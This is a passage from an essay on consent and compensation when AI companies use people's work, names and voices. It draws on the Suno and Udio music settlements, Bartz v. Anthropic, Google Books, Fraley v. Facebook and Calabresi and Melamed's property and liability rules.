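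Sora may return under another owner. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划"复活"Sora*, summarises a report that OpenAI is negotiating to hand it to a film-technology start-up co-founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. They haven't settled the terms, including whether the start-up gets the model's weights. People who let OpenAI use their faces agreed to their use in a social app under OpenAI's rules. A professional film tool from another company would be a new use, and the start-up would have to ask for their consent again.

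### Udio and Suno

Udio and Suno generate songs from a short description. The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both in June 2024 for training on their recordings. Several of those suits have since ended in licences.

Universal settled with Udio first, in October 2025, announcing a "compensatory legal settlement" and, separately, licences for a new service trained on authorised music (Universal Music Group, 2025). Universal thus resolved past use with a payment and a release and permitted new use with a licence, the separation the judges insisted on in *Davis v. Blige*. Universal's artists can choose whether to take part, and Music Connection reports that those who do will earn money from both training and the songs the service generates. Udio kept its old model running in the meantime but stopped users from exporting songs. Warner settled with Udio in November,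 according to Bloomberg's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025).

Warner settled with Suno the same month. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno* quotes a promise that artists will have "full control" over whether and how new AI songs use their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions. The promise covers new songs but includes nothing about training on recordings, which Warner usually owns. A Warner singer can therefore keep her voice out of new AI songs, but it is less clear whether she can keep her albums out of the training data.

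Suno released its licensed models, called v6, on 9 September 2026 and retired all its earlier ones the same day. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno had agreed to do so in its settlement with Warner. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) quotes Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, as saying that the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" and without data from Universal or Sony, which are still suing. By refusing to settle, these two companies have kept their catalogues out of v6 and preserved their claims over the earlier models. Suno has admitted in court that it used a downloading program to obtain training audio from YouTube.

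Retiring the old models goes further than almost any other company has gone after launching without consent, but it doesn't put musicians back where they were. Brody said that the most important ingredient of v6 was what the team had learned about users' tastes. Suno generates two versions of every song and records which one the user prefers, so it learned what to build next from years of running the unlicensed models. It also raised money on the strength of those models. *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, a Reuters story published by KSL, gives the company's recent valuation as $5.4 billion.

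The same story reports that Suno is still developing "opt-in experiences built around individual artists", which will pay the artists who join. Most musicians have no such offer yet, and those without a contract at one of the licensing companies have had no say in the deals. Some of them have sued. The proposed class action by Jason Isbell and others concerns what Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026) calls name-indexing and style-replication, meaning that Suno allegedly built a system that connects an artist's name with a way of sounding like that artist. The suit doesn't depend on copyright. Klein's *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (2026) reports Suno's response that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech.

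Suno is right that a critic can write that a song sounds like Jason Isbell without asking him. But the critic is informing a reader, whereas a name in a music generator is a control for producing the imitation, and the company earns money each time somebody uses it. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case and 16 more artists joined, including The Chicks. The case can now go ahead, but the judge hasn't found Suno liable.

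Some companies have not got past the complaint stage. In early 2026, SAG-AFTRA condemned Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns 'Unacceptable' Seedance 2.0 AI Videos* also quotes the Human Artistry Campaign, an advocacy group, on "unauthorized deepfakes and voice clones of actors". The campaign wanted the authorities to stop the service and was not interested in a licence.

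### Settling with a whole class

A record company can negotiate for thousands of artists because it owns their recordings. Authors and others without such a representative can deal with a company together through a class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position. If the case settles, the court notifies the class, and the settlement binds everyone who doesn't opt out, provided a judge finds the terms fair, reasonable and adequate.

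A settlement can look like mass consent after the fact, and Google tried to use one that way. Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking their copyright owners, and showed short extracts in its search results. Authors and publishers sued in 2005. The settlement the parties proposed would have paid copyright owners for the scanning and let Google sell access to entire books. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in March 2011. Anthropic's settlement with authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* was narrower. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirate copies wasn't. The company settled a few months later, and Alsup gave preliminary approval in September.

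| | Google Books, rejected in 2011 | *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company had used | About 12 million scanned books | Pirated copies of about 482,000 listed books |
| Payment | At least $60 for each scanned book, then 63 per cent of revenue from its use | $1.5 billion in all, or about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees |
| If the owner did nothing | Google could sell access to her book if it was out of print | She gave up her past claims over the book, and got money only if she filed a claim |
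| If she refused | She could leave the settlement, or stay in it and withdraw her book | She could leave the settlement and sue alone |
| Copies already made | Google could keep its scans unless she asked in time for their removal | Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but can keep its models |
| Future use | Licensed by default | Not licensed |

Chin rejected the Google deal partly because it went beyond the lawsuit, which was about scanning and short extracts. A class settlement may release only claims that arise from the dispute before the court. This one would have let Google start selling complete books, a separate business it had no right to enter, by treating owners' failure to answer a notice as permission. Chin also thought that making owners come forward to protect their rights, when Google had copied their books without asking, was contrary to the purpose of copyright. He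 held that Congress should decide what happens to the many books whose owners nobody could find, rather than private parties whose deal would have given Google a near-monopoly over them.

About 6,800 members of the class had opted out. Chin suggested that an opt-in version would meet many of the objections, but Google had said it wouldn't be workable, which was probably true for forgotten books. Some readers lost out from the decision, since a library of millions of out-of-print books would have been very useful. The authors kept the right to refuse sales of their whole books, but they had never had a right to refuse the scanning. In 2013 Chin ruled that scanning the books and showing extracts was fair use, and an appeal court agreed in 2015, so Google owed the authors nothing.

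The *Bartz* settlement avoids Chin's main objection because it releases only claims about Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025, and only for the books on the list. It doesn't cover anything a model produces, so an author could still sue if Claude reproduced her chapters. It also gives Anthropic no licence to train on an author's next book or to download the listed ones again. To be on the list, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely copyright registration, so many self-published and foreign authors received no money and released no claims.

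Even this narrower settlement doesn't rest on consent. An author who never opened the notice has lost a claim without agreeing to anything. The settlement binds her because a judge examined it and because hundreds of thousands of separate trials would help nobody. Emergency research likewise depends on outside approval rather than later consent. A judge's approval is a good enough reason to end a dispute about the past, but a poor reason to start a new use of somebody's work or name.

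### From books to names

American courts have already approved one large class settlement over the use of personal identity. Facebook used to show people advertisements with a friend's name and profile picture because the friend had "liked" the advertiser. Five users sued under California's section 3344, which sets minimum damages of $750 per person. Facebook settled *Fraley v. Facebook* for $20 million and promised users more control over such advertisements. In 2013 Judge Richard Seeborg approved payments of $15 each to the roughly 600,000 people who had filed claims, out of a class of about 150 million.

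The $15 payment was 2 per cent of the $750 legal minimum, but paying everyone in the class the minimum would have taken more than $110 billion, which no court was going to order. When a company uses millions of people's identities, the sum for each person shrinks to almost nothing, so the company can skip the consent the law requires and pay each person a small amount afterwards.

Chin's reasoning about future use ought to apply to identity at least as strongly as to books. If Superhuman settled with the several hundred people in Angwin's proposed class, the settlement could release claims over the comments the company issued between August 2025 and March 2026. It shouldn't allow the company to relaunch Expert Review with the names of everyone who missed the notice. A company that sells a writer's out-of-print novel through a database is at least selling something she wrote, but new advice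 under her name would be words she didn't write.

The method of payment would carry over less well to names and voices. The *Bartz* settlement could pay the same amount for every book because copyright damages fall within a common range for all works and a public register shows which works qualify. No register lists people's names or voices, although a company that displays particular names can produce its own list. The harm also varies much more between people. Stephen King's name could sell far more subscriptions than a local reporter's, but the reporter may suffer more if an editor believes she gave the bad advice that appeared under her name. A class settlement could pay everyone a flat minimum and let people with larger losses opt out, as they can now.

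A publisher can settle for a book it controls, and *Bartz* splits many payments between author and publisher, but the right to a living person's voice normally belongs to that person alone. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her old hits in a commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The Ninth Circuit held in 1988 that Midler could sue even though the agency had licensed the song from the copyright owner, because the advertisers had taken her identity. The Suno licences therefore had to include a separate opt-in for names and voices.

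Neither kind of settlement pays writers for the imitation of their style. The writers in *Bartz* got money because Anthropic had kept pirated files, not because its models can write like them. If the company had bought and scanned one copy of each book, they would have had no claim left to settle under Alsup's ruling.

### Bargaining once the product exists

Once a product contains someone's voice, what she can get for agreeing depends on what happens if she refuses.

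In an invented example, a narrator's voice is worth $10,000 more to a company than the next-best voice, and its use will cost her $3,000 in lost work. Once the company has built its product around her voice, replacing it would cost the company a further $15,000. The two sides always settle halfway between the least she would accept and the most the company would pay.

| When the company asks | If she refuses | Range of possible fees | Fee | Compared with no use at all |
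|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The company uses another voice | $3,000 to $10,000 | $6,500 | $3,500 better off |
| After launch, and a court would order removal | The company must rebuild the product | $3,000 to $25,000 | $14,000 | $11,000 better off |
| After launch, and she can't afford to sue | The use continues | $0 to $1,000 | $500 | $2,500 worse off |

In the last row, her signature is worth only $1,000 to the company, because it just lowers the risk of a lawsuit. She loses the $3,000 whether she signs or not, so taking $500 is sensible. Nobody has threatened or deceived her, and the contract would probably be valid. Yet she ends up worse off than if the company had left her alone, which could not happen if it had asked before launch.

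Asking late can therefore cost a company a lot or very little. Warner fits the second row. It could afford lawyers and could claim up to $150,000 for each recording that Suno had wilfully infringed, so it got a settlement, licences and the retirement of the old models. A freelance narrator usually fits the third row. Minimum damages, payment of the winner's legal fees and class actions move people like her towards the second row, but they don't get everyone there, as the $15 from Facebook shows.

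The problem with the second row is that a narrator who can force the company to rebuild its product can demand far more than her voice was worth to it. The company can fairly complain about this if it honestly believed it had permission, for example because an agency without authority sold it a licence. A company that chose to build without asking has less reason to complain.

Superhuman made later consent more credible by switching Expert Review off before inviting experts to join a new version. An expert who ignored the invitation lost nothing further. If a company suspends the use while it asks, and pays for past use whether or not the person agrees to future use, someone who refuses ends up nearly where she would have been if the company had never used her identity.

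### Permission or payment

A court can order a company to stop using a voice, or let it continue but make it pay an amount the court sets. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished these two approaches in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, or permission rule, anyone who wants something must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, or payment rule, they may take it without the owner's agreement but must pay what a court or other third party decides it is worth.

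Payment rules help when bargaining would fail. In their example, a town wants to turn land with 1,000 separate owners into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the town and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, so a sale would benefit everybody. But each owner knows that the town needs every plot, and if enough of them hold out for more than their share, the town gives up. A payment rule solves this by letting the town take the land at a price set by a court.

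A general model trained on millions of people's work doesn't need every person the way the park needs every plot, because the developer can leave out anyone who refuses. Asking everyone would still be expensive, which is a real argument for a payment rule in training, but not when a company sells one narrator's voice.

American law already lets any musician record a new version of a released song by paying a fixed royalty, and the songwriter can't refuse. Few people think this wrongs songwriters, and it has given the public many good recordings. But listeners know that a cover is somebody else's performance. The law has no equivalent licence for a singer's voice because listeners may mistake an imitation for the singer, as in Midler's case, where they may think she agreed to advertise the car.

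Calabresi and Melamed also explain why the law punishes thieves instead of charging them the price of what they took. If a thief only had to pay the price, anybody could turn a permission rule into a payment rule by taking first. Launching first and settling later has the same effect whenever the settlement costs no more than a licence. New York's criminal provision and its exemplary damages, and California's claim on a company's profits, make sense as ways of preventing this. *Bartz* is an awkward case because Anthropic paid less for each pirated book than another company was paying for permission. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a share of $5,000 a title for a three-year licence to train on their books. The comparison isn't exact, because that licence covered future use of selected titles and Anthropic got no future rights. Even so, a $1.5 billion settlement may deter a small firm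 more than a very rich one.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gives a reason why even full compensation can be unfair. Compensation restores the person to the position she would have been in without the act, so whoever acted keeps all of the gain. In the narrator's example, full compensation is $3,000. If the company had asked first, she could have bargained for part of the gain and would have got $6,500. Courts often try to award the fee a person would have negotiated, which they estimate from what other people accepted. If most of those people signed after launch, in the position shown in the third row, that market rate will be too low.

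Money also can't give people the control that is part of consent. Lehrman could be paid for the jobs he lost to Kyle Snow, but no fee would give him control over what subscribers made Kyle Snow say. Offering someone money for a synthetic sexual image made of them would be an insult. Some writers told surveyors they would join a paid licence, which suggests that payment often persuades people to consent, but those writers still wanted to be asked.

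A payment rule is more useful where the law gives people no right to refuse. A novelist can't stop a chatbot from imitating her style, so paying her without her consent would be better than paying her nothing. Several European countries already charge a levy on devices that copy music and books and distribute the money among creators. A similar levy on AI companies could be paid out without tracing which writers a model had learned from. It would also go to novelists who object to the models altogether, who could decline the money but would have no way to stop the use.
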